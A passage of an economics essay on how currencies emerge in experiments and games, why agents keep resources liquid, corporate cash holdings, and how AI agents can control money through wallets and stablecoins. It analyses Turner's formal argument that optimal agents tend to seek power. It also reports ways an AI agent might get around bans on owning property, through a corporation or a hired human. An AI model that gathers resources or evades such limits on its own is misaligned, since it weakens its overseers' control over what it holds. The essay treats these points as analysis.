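In *Gift Exchange versus Monetary Exchange*, Duffy and Puzzello (2013) used a more realistic economy, with groups of 6 or 14 people. Traders bargained in pairs over how much to produce and how many tokens to pay, then all met in a central market where they could restock. As in the ticket game, a norm of giving could in theory do better than money, but people included tokens in 80–100% of their proposals. Groups without tokens exchanged only small quantities, and their welfare was clearly lower. This welfare result differs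 from Camera and Casari's, perhaps because traders here could hold any number of tokens and adjust the price.

All of these people had used money for most of their lives, so they might have accepted tokens out of habit. But in *Is Money Essential?*, Jiang, Norman and colleagues found that tokens raised output and welfare only in economies where accepting them was an equilibrium. This is evidence against habit, because people who accepted tokens out of habit would have accepted them in the other economies too.

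A group's history can make a token less useful. In *Experimental Evidence on the Essentiality and Neutrality of Money*, Duffy and Puzzello found that tokens improved welfare when a group had them from the start, but not when the experimenters introduced them by surprise after the group had been trading without them.

### Prisoners and players

Outside the laboratory, traders have to find their own token because no experimenter chooses one for them. The economist R. A. Radford reported in 1945 that prisoners of war had used cigarettes as currency. Cigarettes meet much of Menger's list, since they are small and uniform and many prisoners wanted to smoke them. But they are weak evidence that people converge on an asset for its liquidity alone, because a prisoner could accept a cigarette in order to smoke it.

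The essay *The Implausibility of the Barter Narrative & Credit Money in Ancient Babylon* points out that these prisoners were already familiar with money, so the camp can't show how people who had never seen money would invent it. The camp is still evidence that people who know what money is, but have none, can settle on a substitute without a government or an experimenter choosing it.

Players of the online fantasy game Diablo II moved from barter to a currency. *Endogenous Currency Formation in An Online Environment* documents this using records from a message board where players arranged trades. It also finds that obstacles to arranging an exchange, such as two players not each having what the other wanted, mattered more than obstacles to knowing what was on offer.

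Neither case shows how often a currency emerges, because people write about the camps and games in which one appeared and may never hear of those in which none did.

### Programs that learn by keeping score

One advantage of programs over people as test subjects is that they can start without any experience of money. In *Money as a Medium of Exchange in an Economy with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Marimon, McGrattan and Sargent (1990) filled the salt, cloth and fish economy with 150 artificial traders. The traders started without information about their own preferences or storage costs, and registered enjoyment and costs only as these occurred.

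Each group of traders shared a *classifier system*, a method invented by the computer scientist John Holland. It is a list of if-then rules with a score for each rule, called its strength. One rule might be "if I hold cloth and my partner holds salt, offer to trade". Rules can also be general, such as "whatever I hold, eat it". A complete list for this economy has 72 rules about trading and 12 about eating. In each period, the program does the following for each trader:

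1. It finds all the trading rules that fit the situation and follows the strongest.
2. After any trade, it follows the strongest eating rule that fits.
3. It credits the eating rule with the enjoyment, minus the cost of storing whatever the trader now holds.
4. It transfers a fixed share of the eating rule's strength to the trading rule that was used just before.
5. It transfers a smaller share of the trading rule's strength to the eating rule from the previous period, which had led to the present situation.

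A rule's strength is the average of what it receives minus what it gives up. Suppose a weaver gets 100 units of enjoyment from eating salt and loses 1 to storing new cloth. The rule "if I hold salt, eat it" then receives 99 and gives up half its strength, so its strength settles at 99 ÷ 1.5 = 66. The rule for trading cloth for salt receives the 33 that the eating rule gives up, and gives up 5% of its own strength, so it settles at about 31. When QuantEcon reran the experiment, the two strengths were 66.2 and 30.0 after 1,000 periods.

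The last two steps let the program learn to use money. A fisher who swaps fish for salt gets no enjoyment from it. But when the fisher later trades the salt for cloth and uses the cloth, part of the reward goes to the rule for that trade. Over later rounds, some of the reward passes to the rule for keeping salt, and then to the rule for accepting it.

In an economy where theory predicts the fundamental equilibrium, the programs came close to it. After 1,000 periods, every weaver held cloth, every salt maker held salt, and 50.6% of the fishers held salt, against a prediction of 50%. Learning was slower when the programs started with random rules and had to create better ones by combining those that had done well. After 2,000 periods, only 31.8% of the fishers held salt. QuantEcon warns that some runs with random rules settle into a pattern with little trade.

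Marimon and colleagues then raised the enjoyment of eating from 100 to 500, which should make weavers speculate. In theory, they would hold fish 29.3% of the time, but they held none after 500 periods or after 1,000. Their strongest rule led them to accept fish, but they then ate it because their eating rule was too general to distinguish fish from other goods.

Eating unwanted fish made some sense in the short term, because storing fish cost 20 per period in this economy, while a weaver who ate it could store new cloth for 1. Keeping the fish brought a benefit only when the weaver later met a salt maker, and the weavers never kept it long enough to learn this. Marimon and colleagues summed up the problem as "patience requires experience", and thought that their programs experimented too little.

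The economy also moved toward the fundamental equilibrium in Model B, where either equilibrium is possible. Halfway through the run, all the weavers held cloth and the economy looked speculative. By period 1,000, about half of them held salt, and the economy had almost reached the fundamental equilibrium. The change came within the first 50 periods in QuantEcon's rerun, so the timing depends on details of the program. Both runs ended with salt in use as money.

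Finally, Marimon and colleagues gave 48 of the 150 traders Kiyotaki and Wright's worthless token, which is free to store. Traders in all three groups came to hold tokens. The table shows how many held tokens in theory and after 1,250 periods of two simulations.

| Group | Theory | Marimon and colleagues | QuantEcon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weavers | 26% | 46% | 22% |
| Fishers | 32% | 28% | 37% |
| Salt makers | 38% | 21% | 37% |

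Marimon and colleagues describe the convergence as remarkably fast, but acceptance of tokens in their run was incomplete. By period 1,250, the salt makers' strongest rule was to refuse tokens in exchange for salt. Salt makers had the least to gain from accepting tokens, since salt was the cheapest good to store. QuantEcon's run is closer to the prediction.

Two features of the design made using the token easier to learn than speculating. Traders saved on storage as soon as they accepted a token, so the first reward didn't depend on foresight. The program also prevented traders from eating tokens, so they couldn't repeat the weavers' mistake with fish. A token was still worth keeping only if other traders accepted it, but each of them had the same immediate reason to try it.

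Duffy reports two later studies, from the late 1990s, in which programs did learn to speculate under some conditions. Staudinger's programs always reached the speculative equilibrium within 5,000 periods when the difference in storage costs was small enough. Başçi's reached it within 1,000 periods in up to 89% of runs, but only when the cost difference was smaller and some traders imitated what did well across the population. Either change alone made little difference. The effect of imitation fits the role Menger gave to copying.

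### Language models trading by barter

Unlike these programs, a language model has been trained on a lot of text about money before it makes its first trade. It can also negotiate in words and search without tiring. In *Will money still exist in the agentic economy?*, Rohit and Imas asked whether such agents could do without money altogether.

In their experiment, each agent starts with one good and wants a different one. There are as many goods as agents, and each agent takes one action per round. An agent succeeds if it gets the good it wants. Rohit and Imas tried four arrangements:

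- *Barter.* Small groups did well, but with 8 to 12 agents, fewer than half succeeded.
- *A central planner.* This was only slightly better than barter.
- *Credit.* Agents could give each other IOUs. This led to some additional trades but didn't work well in larger groups, and no IOU became money.
- *An exchange with money.* Agents could make bids and offers in a common currency and see the results. All of them got what they wanted. In a run with eight agents, the exchange received 23 messages and sent 23.

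Barter gets harder quickly as the group grows. If wants are random, an agent in a group of eight has a one-in-seven chance that the owner of the good it wants also wants what the agent has. In a group of twelve, the chance is one in eleven. The number of possible pairs also rises from 28 to 66. So most agents need to accept something they don't want and pass it on, as fishers do with salt.

The exchange gave the agents a single place to trade and a method of matching bids with offers, as well as money, so its 100% success rate doesn't show how much money alone contributed. The central planner offered coordination without money, but its poor results are better evidence of how these models handled the task than of the limits of planning. Since the exchange satisfied everyone, a distribution of the goods that did so must have existed, and a planner that knew who had and wanted each good could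 have found it by going through a list.

The failure of IOUs is more relevant to convergence. According to Rohit and Imas, the models could all say in conversation that it would be smart to turn IOUs into money, but they didn't do it. Rohit and Imas call the agents state-of-the-art, but that label goes out of date within months, and a stronger model might do better. The same models might also do better with more practice, because each agent needed to get only one good and had little chance to learn from earlier purchases. The programs of Marimon and colleagues started with no information about money but had 1,000 periods or more to learn.

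### Why knowing about money isn't enough

In these experiments, traders usually converged on one asset when they traded repeatedly and the asset was simple and cheap to hold. Their choice of asset depended mostly on what had paid off before and what the experimenter had supplied, and less on foresight. Foresight was clearest among the students with tickets, who had only one asset to consider and paid nothing to hold it.

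An agent that accepts an IOU it can't use is betting that another agent will take it later, so it needs to know which IOU the others will accept. If eight agents can all issue IOUs, there are eight possible currencies, and an IOU from an unreliable agent may be worthless. All eight agents could agree that one of these should become money and still choose different ones. Two friends who lose each other in an unfamiliar city have the same problem. Both know that they should go to the same landmark, but neither knows which one the other will choose.

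People in the laboratory experiments with tickets and tokens didn't have to choose which token to use, because there was only one kind. These results therefore don't show that people can coordinate on money and language models can't. A fairer comparison would give the models a single worthless token and many rounds of trade, or give people eight kinds of IOU and little time. The prisoners and the Diablo II players did have to choose among many goods, but they could trade repeatedly. The Diablo II players also had a public message board where they could see what others were asking for.

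An agent that knows what others will accept may still not act on that knowledge. Duffy's weavers knew exactly how the computer would play, yet many refused fish. They only had to accept a small loss at first to trade more quickly later, without coordinating with the fishers or salt makers. Traders who learn from past payoffs can easily miss such an opportunity, because the loss comes first and they may give up before they see the benefit.

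An AI agent that trades with people can use their money, but new AI agents that trade only with one another, on a platform without a currency, would face all of these difficulties. We should therefore be much less confident that they would converge on one asset. If they did, it would most likely be whichever asset the platform's designers had made easiest to hold and pass on.

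## Why an agent would keep resources uncommitted, and what that costs

A weaver in the salt, cloth and fish economy always knows that she wants salt. She might hold fish to get salt sooner, but she would have no reason to if she could always find someone willing to trade salt for cloth. Most real agents have another reason to hold something liquid, because they don't know what they will need. Better markets don't remove this reason, since making sellers easier to find doesn't help a buyer who doesn't yet know what to buy.

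John Maynard Keynes made the precautionary motive for holding money a standard part of economics in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936). He distinguished it from the transactions motive, which covers payments the holder already expects, such as next week's wages, and from the speculative motive, a bet that other assets will become cheaper. The precautionary motive covers sudden expenses and unforeseen chances to buy something on favourable terms. It also covers debts of a fixed sum of money, since money will pay those whatever happens to other prices. An AI agent that owed a cloud provider a fixed number of dollars each month would have the same reason to keep dollars.

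### The value of choosing later

The economist David Kreps formalized the idea in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979). In his model, an agent chooses a menu now and one item from that menu later. A diner who might want either fish or lamb will prefer a menu that offers both, although she will eat only one dish. If she is certain to want fish, she gains nothing from having lamb on the menu.

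Kreps assumed that an agent never prefers a menu to a longer one that contains it, and added one further consistency condition. He proved that such an agent chooses as if it expected to have one of several possible tastes and to pick the best item for whichever taste it turned out to have. The value of a menu A is then

V(A) = Σ over s of [ max over x in A of U(x, s) ]

where U(x, s) is how much item x is worth to the agent if its taste is s. The agent picks the best item separately for each taste, because it chooses after it knows its taste. An agent that had to choose today would need one item for all the tastes together, and the total could never be higher and would usually be lower. The difference is the value of flexibility.

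The agent doesn't need to be able to list the possible tastes. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001) note in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* that Kreps later reinterpreted his model as one of unforeseen contingencies, in which the agent knows only that something it hasn't thought of may happen.

A small example shows how much flexibility can be worth. A software agent has the final goal of stopping a wheat disease, and next month it will pay for either laboratory tests, a field trial or satellite images. The value of each option is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 (no help) to 1 (the most help the agent's budget could buy). The three values are independent, and the agent will learn them just before it chooses.

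The agent could spend its budget today on a laboratory booking that it can't change or resell. This is worth 1/2 on average. Or it could keep the money and buy whichever kind of work turns out best. If there are k possible uses, the chance that all of them are worth less than some level x is x^k. For three uses and a level of 0.5, for example, it is 1/8. The average value of the best use is therefore

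∫₀¹ (1 − x^k) dx = k/(k + 1)

This is 1/2 for one use and 3/4 for three.

Waiting usually costs money. Suppose last-minute charges and fees take a share c of the agent's budget, and the work it gets is worth less in the same proportion. Holding money is then better than holding the booking if (1 − c) × 3/4 > 1/2, or c < 1/3, so the agent should be willing to lose up to a third of its budget to be able to choose later.

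The table shows how the answer changes with the number of possible uses.

| Possible uses | Average value of the best | Gain from the last use added | Largest loss worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | – | 0% |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 25% |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.083 | 33% |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.050 | 37.5% |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.009 | 45% |

The acceptable loss stays below 50% however many uses there are, because the best use is worth at most 1 and the booking is worth 1/2.

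The example also depends on the three values being independent. If all three kinds of work are valuable when the disease spreads and useless when it doesn't, the best of the three is hardly better than any one of them, so money has little advantage over the booking.

If the agent already knows that it needs laboratory tests, money has no advantage over the booking. The booking gives it the full value of the tests, and money gives it that value minus the conversion loss, so the booking is better for any c above zero. A machine that makes paperclips and knows exactly how much steel wire it will need next year should buy the wire now, unless storing it is expensive or its price is likely to fall.

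### Uncertainty that the agent expects to resolve

If an agent doesn't know what it will need, money is worth holding only if the agent expects to find out in time. *Flexibility and Uncertainty* (Jones and Ostroy, 1984) relates the value of flexibility to how much information an agent expects to receive, and uses this relation to build a simple model of the demand for money.

Their point is easy to add to the example. Let q be the chance that the agent learns the three values before it has to choose. If it learns them, money is worth (1 − c) × 3/4. If it doesn't, it has to pick one kind of work blindly, and money is worth only (1 − c) × 1/2. On average, money then beats the booking if

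c < q/(2 + q)

If the agent is certain to learn the values, this gives the same limit of 1/3 as before. With an even chance of learning them, it should accept a loss of at most 20%, and with a 1 in 10 chance, less than 5%. If it will never learn more, it should commit its budget today to avoid even the smallest conversion loss, although it is just as uncertain about which work is best.

An AI agent with a year-long project and a vague brief may learn a lot along the way, so it has more reason to keep resources uncommitted than an agent with complete instructions and an hour to finish, which has little to learn.

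Opportunities may also arrive one at a time and disappear if the agent declines them. Baldwin and Meyer (1978), in *Liquidity Preference Under Uncertainty*, modelled an investor with limited capital who must decide on long-term investments one by one without knowing which will come later. Suppose the wheat agent gets its three offers this way and money converts without loss. If it declines the first two, it must take the last, which is worth 1/2 on average. It should therefore take the second offer only if that is worth more than 1/2. With this rule, it can expect to get 0.625 if it declines the first offer, so it should take the first only if that is worth more than 0.625.

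The agent should reject an average offer at the start, because accepting it means giving up the chance of a better one. Waiting for a good offer gets the agent about 0.695 on average, compared with 0.5 for accepting the first offer and 0.75 for comparing all three before choosing.

### Assets that are hard to redeploy

The laboratory booking is an extreme case because the agent can't resell it at all. Most assets fall between this and money. In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), the economist Oliver Williamson used the term asset specificity for how much value an asset loses when its owner moves it from its intended use to the next best one. A steel die that stamps the doors of one model of car is worth little more than scrap to anyone but the carmaker. A delivery van keeps most of its value because many businesses can use one.

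Suppose that the wheat agent can exchange its booking for either of the other two kinds of work, but loses a share s of the value when it does. It will keep the booking if laboratory tests turn out best, or nearly best, and exchange it otherwise. On average the booking is then worth

1/2 + (1 − s)²/4

If s is 1, the booking is completely specific and worth 1/2, as before. If s is 0, it is as flexible as money that converts without loss, and worth 3/4. At s = 0.5 it is worth 0.5625, so money is better only if it loses less than 25% on conversion. At s = 0.2 it is worth 0.66, so money is better only if it loses less than 12%.

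Money therefore has to be easier to convert than the alternative to be the better thing to hold. If both lose 20% on conversion, money is worth 0.60 and the booking 0.66, because the owner of the booking can sometimes use it directly and lose nothing, while the owner of money always has to convert it. The booking is worth more at any equal conversion loss in the example. This explains why cattle could compete with coins for a long time, and why an agent that runs on computer chips might prefer spare chips to money unless money is clearly more liquid.

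Owning specialised assets also exposes a company to what economists call the hold-up problem. Once a supplier has made the steel die, the car company can demand a lower price for the doors, because the supplier can't sell them to anyone else. Williamson argued that companies protect themselves from this with long-term contracts, or by merging so that one owner controls both sides. This protection is worth paying for because specialised assets are often cheaper or more productive than general ones. If the early booking bought 25% more laboratory work than the same money would buy next month, its average value would rise from 0.5 to 0.625, and money would be better only if it lost less than one sixth of its value when converted.

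An AI agent without legal standing couldn't rely on a court to enforce a long-term contract or protect its bank balance, and it couldn't merge with its supplier. It would therefore have more reason than a company to avoid assets that tie it to one partner.

### Flexibility and the definition of power

Alexander Turner and colleagues arrived at a similar measure while studying AI. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* turns the ability to achieve a wide range of goals into a number called POWER. For an agent in state s,

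POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [ V*(s, γ) − R(s) ]

The symbols have the following meanings:

- R is a reward function, which gives every state a score and represents one possible goal.
- V*(s, γ) is the highest total reward the agent could collect, starting from s, if R were its goal.
- γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.
- R(s) is the reward for the state where the agent already is. The formula subtracts it because the agent can't do anything about it.
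- (1 − γ)/γ turns the remaining total into an amount per step.

In the wheat example, money lets the agent move to any one of three states (tests, field trial or images) and stay there. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the best of the three has a reward of 0.8 per step. The agent's discounted future reward is 0.9 × 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 7.2. Multiplying this by 0.1/0.9 gives 0.8, the reward per step. So for each goal, the formula gives the reward per step of the best state within reach, and POWER is the average of this over all goals. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, POWER is 3/4 for the agent with money and 1/2 for the agent with the booking.

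Turner and colleagues calculate two such values: 1/2 for a state that the agent can never leave, and 2/3 for a state that gives it a choice of two states. They also prove that POWER is greatest in a state from which the agent can reach every state in one step and stay there. With k equally uncertain states, that maximum is k/(k + 1).

POWER and Kreps's formula both take the best available item for each possibility, then average or add up the results. The two are even more similar when an agent chooses repeatedly, such as when deciding each month how much to save. Krishna and Sadowski's *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility* extends Kreps's approach to such decisions with Bellman equations, which express the value of a situation in terms of the values of the situations it can lead to next. V* also satisfies a Bellman equation.

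But the two formulas differ in who is uncertain about the agent's goal. The agent in Kreps's model doesn't know what it will want, while each possible agent in the definition of POWER knows its goal from the start, and only the person doing the calculation is uncertain.

This difference can change which resources agents hold. Suppose three agents have equal budgets and know what their goals require. The first needs laboratory tests, the second a field trial and the third satellite images. Money loses 10% on conversion. An observer who doesn't know their goals would calculate that money has more POWER than any single booking, 0.675 against 0.5. Yet all three agents would spend their money at once on different things rather than hold it, because they would gain nothing by waiting and lose 10%.

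Our ignorance of an agent's goal therefore can't give the agent a reason to hold money, because the agent itself needs to be uncertain. Turner (2022) acknowledges in an appendix to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* ("Seeking Power can be a detour") that the option with more POWER isn't always the best. The thesis also describes a game in which a human tells an AI its objective only after the AI has started to act. Until then, the AI does best by maximizing its average performance over the objectives it thinks plausible. In this game the AI shares the observer's uncertainty, and it would hold money if the conversion loss were below a third.

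POWER also doesn't separate liquidity from generality of use. It depends on which states an agent can reach, not on whether the agent reaches them by paying someone or by using its own equipment. A workshop that could do all three kinds of work would have the same POWER as enough money to buy any of them. The measure is useful for comparing how flexible two positions are, but a high score isn't evidence that the flexibility comes from liquidity.

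The result also depends on which goals the calculation includes and how likely each one is. Turner and colleagues point out that if every possible goal favours the same state, that state has the highest POWER even if the agent can never leave it. Similarly, if laboratory tests were certain to be best for the wheat agent, the booking would be as good as money.

### What extra options cost

Kreps's main assumption is that an extra option can't hurt an agent that gives up nothing to get it, since the agent can ignore it. This assumption has exceptions. Dekel and colleagues extended his model to agents that sometimes prefer commitment, such as a dieter who chooses a restaurant that doesn't serve dessert. Options can also hurt an agent if other people know about them. A buyer who really can't pay more than $500 may get a better price than one who can.

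Agents usually have to give something up to keep their options open. Liquid assets usually earn less than other assets of similar risk, which economists call *rate-of-return dominance*. This long puzzled them, because people hold banknotes, which pay no interest, when they could own safe bonds that do. The usual answer is that liquidity itself is worth something. In *Liquidity, Business Cycles, and Monetary Policy*, Kiyotaki and Moore (2001) model an economy that gives money no special role, and people there still use it because their other assets are harder to sell.

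The longer an agent holds money, the more return it loses. Suppose the wheat agent gives up 5% a year by holding money, and that money otherwise converts without loss. If it learns after one year which work is best, it has given up 5% to keep a choice worth a third. If it learns only after eight years, it has given up 34%, which is more than the choice was worth, and it would have done better to commit at the start.

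Each additional option also adds less value than the one before. Going from one option to two raises the average value of the best one by 0.167, but going from three to four raises it by only 0.05. If keeping each additional option open loses the agent 0.06, it should stop at three.

The size of a reserve follows the same logic. Suppose that the agent's unexpected expenses next year are equally likely to come to anything between $0 and $100. Each dollar it holds costs it 5 cents in lost returns. Each dollar it needs and doesn't have costs it 25 cents, because it has to borrow on bad terms. The first dollar of reserve is almost certain to be useful. The agent has only a 20% chance of needing the 80th, and 20% of 25 cents is exactly the 5 cents that the dollar costs to hold. The best reserve is therefore $80, and in general

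reserve = largest possible expense × (1 − cost of holding a dollar ÷ cost of lacking one)

as long as lacking a dollar costs more than holding one. Otherwise the agent should hold nothing. Three changes to the example show what should affect the size of a reserve:

- *Risk.* If expenses could reach $200, the reserve would double to $160.
- *Access to credit.* If the agent could borrow at a cost of only 10 cents per dollar, the reserve would fall to $50.
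- *Lost returns.* If holding a dollar cost 10 cents instead of 5, the reserve would fall to $60.

In every case, the reserve is finite, and the agent should use the rest of its resources. So the precautionary motive predicts that agents will keep an amount of money that depends on their circumstances, rather than accumulate as much as possible.

### How much cash companies keep

Companies can be used to test these predictions because they work in very different industries, decide how much cash to hold, and publish accounts if they are listed on a stock exchange. "Cash" in these accounts normally includes short-term investments such as Treasury bills. Companies are an imperfect model for agents with different final goals, because nearly all of them are trying to make money. But a drug company and an airline need very different things to make money, and both could in principle keep their reserves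 in some other form.

In 2009, Thomas Bates, Kathleen Kahle and René Stulz published *Why Do U.S. Firms Hold So Much More Cash than They Used To?*, which reports that the average US industrial company held 10.5% of its assets in cash in 1980 and 23.2% in 2006. They attributed much of the rise to cash flows becoming harder to predict. Companies had also come to hold less inventory and spend more on research, which lenders are reluctant to finance because they can't seize an unfinished idea and sell it.

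*The Evolution of Corporate Cash* (Graham and Leary, 2017) examines data from 1920 to 2014. Average cash holdings were also about 25% of assets in the 1940s, then fell over the next two decades by about as much as they later rose. The rise after 1980 came entirely from companies that were new to the stock market. Established companies didn't increase their cash until after 2000, and the typical change within a company since the Second World War was zero or negative.

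This weakens the claim that companies saved more because they saw their risks grow, but the precautionary motive could still explain why some companies hold more cash than others. The newcomers with the most cash had low profits, low sales and little access to debt, and many worked in technology or health. Such companies can expect surprises and would struggle to borrow when one came. Graham and Leary also found that most of the links between a company's characteristics and its cash holdings had been stable since the 1920s, despite enormous changes in financial markets.

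More recent data suggest that risk matters less than opportunity. Karlye Dilts Stedman, Blake Marsh and Phillip An, economists at the Kansas City Fed, compared public companies at the end of 2023 and reported how much higher the cash ratio is when a characteristic is one standard deviation higher, which is a typical difference between companies:

- Investment opportunities, measured by a company's market value relative to its book assets, raise the ratio by nearly 5 percentage points, compared with about 7 before the pandemic.
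- Profitability raises it by about 3 to 4 points.
- Risk also raises it, but by less than either of these. Swings in a company's share price matter more than swings in its cash flow.

Dilts Stedman and colleagues count only risk as a precautionary motive, and so conclude that precaution plays a smaller role. Keynes's definition was wider because it included unforeseen opportunities. A company that keeps cash so it can invest quickly is behaving like the wheat agent, which isn't guarding against risk but waiting to buy the best work until it knows which work that is. However, a high market value can have many causes, so this is only indirect evidence that companies hold cash for flexibility.

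A company with many investment opportunities may not need much cash if its income rises at the same time. When its productivity rises lastingly, its income and investment needs grow together, and it can pay for the investment out of the income. *What Drives Corporate Savings* (Chen, Giroud and colleagues, 2026) shows that, roughly for this reason, existing models of investment predict lower cash holdings than companies really have. Chen and colleagues get realistic cash holdings only by combining expensive outside finance, lasting changes in productivity, and short-lived shocks that make income unpredictable. An AI agent that received more money exactly when it had more work to do would likewise need little in reserve.

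During the pandemic, the companies with the worst access to credit saved the most, as the reserve formula predicts. Singer and Yang (2025), in *Corporate Cash Accumulation During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, report that the cash ratio of the median US public company rose from about 12% to over 20% by mid-2021. They scored companies by how hard it was for them to raise money from outside. In ordinary years, each extra point on this score was associated with about 0.2 percentage points more growth in the cash ratio over a year. In 2021, the figure was about 1.3 percentage points in most industries.

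The pattern reversed during 2020 in airlines, hotels, car makers and the other industries that suffered most, where each extra point on the score went with about 0.5 percentage points less growth in cash. Singer and Yang think these companies needed their money immediately and couldn't save. Reserves are meant to be used this way, so the agents with the greatest need for a liquid asset may not be the ones who hold the most of it. Singer and Yang also suspect that many companies in other industries kept saving in 2021 because they were slow to notice that the danger had eased, which would make that saving a mistake rather than a precaution.

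Evidence on lost returns is more divided. The cost of carry is the gap between what a company pays for its capital and what it earns on its liquid assets. In *Can Changes in the Cost of Carry Explain the Dynamics of Corporate "Cash" Holdings?* (2016), Azar, Kagy and Schmalz attribute changes in corporate cash holdings over time, in the US and abroad, to changes in this gap. For many years, US companies in effect had to keep liquid assets in accounts that paid no interest, so high interest rates made cash expensive to hold. Graham and Leary, who study a longer period, disagree. They find that companies tend to hold less cash when the cost of carry is high, but they find no such relationship between year-to-year changes in the two.

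A third study may explain part of the disagreement. In *Cost of carry, financial constraints, and dynamics of corporate cash holdings*, Eskandari and Zamanian (2022) found that US manufacturers with easy access to finance hold less cash when the cost of carry is higher, but found no such relationship among those with poor access. The reserve formula gives a similar result. If lacking a dollar costs 10 cents, a rise in the holding cost from 4 to 8 cents cuts the best reserve from $60 to $20. If lacking a dollar costs a full dollar, because the company would have to abandon a valuable project, the same rise cuts the reserve only from $96 to $92.

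Companies also hold cash for reasons unrelated to liquidity. *Understanding the Rise in Corporate Cash* finds that precaution explains the cash US companies keep at home but not the cash they keep abroad, which varies with tax rates. Until a reform at the end of 2017, US companies could put off paying tax on foreign profits by leaving them in foreign subsidiaries. Sometimes cash simply accumulates. In a 2026 survey of 309 finance professionals (Treasury & Risk, 2026), 46% said their company's balances had grown since 2025, and 89% of these cited rising income from operations as a reason. Graham and Leary likewise found that much of the year-to-year variation in cash holdings comes from profits coming in and investments using them up, and that companies follow their cash targets only loosely.

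If companies save in order to invest later, their reserves should fall when good opportunities appear. The St. Louis Fed's *Financing R&D Spending* (2026) reports that average cash holdings as a share of assets, weighted by company size, rose by 9.1 percentage points between 1990 and 2010. Between 2020 and 2024 they fell by 3.4 points while research spending rose, partly because of investment in AI. At the 90th percentile, among the companies with the most cash, the fall was 14.9 points. Some of the decline may come from companies spending what they had saved during the pandemic, so the timing doesn't prove that they had been saving for research.

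These companies have converged on holding cash much more than on how much to hold. Nearly all hold some, and in the decade before the pandemic the median company held about 12% of its assets in cash, with the rest in less liquid assets such as buildings, equipment and inventory. But Graham and Leary show that the spread between companies more than doubled from 1980 to 2000, and a growing number held over 80% of their assets in cash.

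Most of these companies also keep part of their reserve in less liquid forms. *A Granular Look into Firms' Cash Portfolios*, a working paper based on nearly four decades of confidential US Census data, finds that portfolios of the same size can differ greatly in liquidity and risk. Besides cash, they contain time deposits, government securities and commercial paper (short-term loans to other companies). Companies with strong precautionary motives choose the more liquid and less risky assets, while others accept some delay or risk for a better return.

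## Money as a holding for AI agents

A company can own bank deposits and Treasury bills, but an AI agent cannot. At most, the agent controls a balance that legally belongs to someone else, and the value of that control depends on who else can access the money.

### Who owns a balance that an agent controls

Controlling money means being able to spend it, while owning it means having a claim that a court will enforce. A finance director may control millions of dollars without owning any of it, and an agent with a wallet can similarly spend money it does not own.

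According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), US law does not recognise AI systems as legal persons, so they have no rights of their own. A balance an agent controls therefore belongs to a person or a company, normally whoever funded it. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have banned AI personhood, which changes little for now but stops judges from recognising it later.

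Bills introduced in the Ohio Legislature and the Missouri House of Representatives would bar AI systems from owning any property, including financial accounts and digital assets. The essay *Ohio House Bill 469* quotes a further clause that would assign an AI system's assets to the person responsible for its "development, deployment, or operation". The developer, deployer and operator could be three different parties, each with a claim to the same assets.

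An agent might get around this by working through a legal person. AI Frontiers notes that the state bans don't settle whether agents could run a corporation. Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, reports that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has proposed letting AI agents own and manage corporations. Pearson also suggests that an agent could pay someone to open an account for it. That person could then keep the money, and the agent would have no legal recourse.

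An agent can spend money it doesn't own, so control matters more than ownership for what it can do today. Ownership affects how long the agent keeps that control, because an owner who wants the money back can use the law to recover it.

### What agents can do with money in late 2026

Payment systems now give agents very different amounts of control, and ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, gives them little. According to *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026), the user adds a card once, then reviews each purchase and approves it with a face or fingerprint scan. The payment network issues a substitute card number, so the agent never sees the real one. OpenAI expects users to delegate whole purchases later, within limits on spending, category or time. An agent with such a limit would still be spending the user's money rather than holding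 its own, because any unspent money stays with the user.

Agents come closer to holding money with *Agent Wallets* from Circle, a company that issues digital dollars. The agent operates a wallet and can pay for services or trade by itself, within limits that the user sets. The user keeps legal and technical custody, and the agent never sees the keys. PaymentsJournal's *Coinbase Unveils Agentic Wallets to Power Autonomous AI Spending and Investing* describes a similar product that also lets agents earn a return on their balance without constant supervision. Businesses that use Coinbase's commercial service have been able to take payments from agents since August, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Enables Businesses to Get Paid by AI Agents* (2026).

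An agent has the most control over a digital wallet if it holds the private key, the secret number that authorises payments. Base's *Wallet setup*, a guide for developers, notes that an agent could make a wallet by generating a random key. It advises against this because the key would then appear in the agent's conversation, where logs or other software could expose it, and anyone who found it could take everything in the wallet.

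Eco's *Coinbase Agentic Wallets* repeats second-hand figures for x402, a standard that lets programs pay for web services. By April 2026, x402 had reportedly handled 165 million transactions worth about $50 million, or about 30 cents each. If the figures are right, agents have so far made many tiny payments, but the figures don't measure how much money agents keep between payments.

### Bank money, stablecoins and bitcoin

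"Money" covers at least three holdings for an AI agent. Bank money is a bank's promise to pay its customer. A *stablecoin* is a token on a blockchain (a shared digital ledger) that a private company issues and promises to redeem at a fixed price, usually one dollar. Bitcoin is a token with no issuer and no promise behind it. They differ most in what an agent needs in order to hold them and in who can take them away.

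| Holding | What the agent needs | Who can block or take it |
|---|---|---|
| Bank money | Use of a person's or company's account | The account's owner, the bank, a court |
| Stablecoins | A key, or use of someone's wallet | The issuer, the wallet's owner, anyone with the key |
| Bitcoin | A key, or use of someone's wallet | The wallet's owner, anyone with the key |

None of the three has many direct uses, so an agent with some other final goal would hold them only to exchange them later.

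Bank money is the easiest kind of money to convert into other resources. BIS's *Anchoring trust in money* (2026), a report from an institution owned by central banks, argues that good money is money people accept "with no questions asked". A dollar in one bank exchanges for a dollar in another, so sellers don't need to investigate the buyer's bank. Stablecoins come close to this but sometimes trade below their promised price. In March 2023, Circle's USDC briefly fell below 90 cents after Circle disclosed that some of its reserves were in Silicon Valley Bank, which had just failed. Stablecoins can also be awkward to move between blockchains. Bitcoin's price changes constantly and few sellers set prices in it, so its owner usually has to sell it for dollars before buying anything else.

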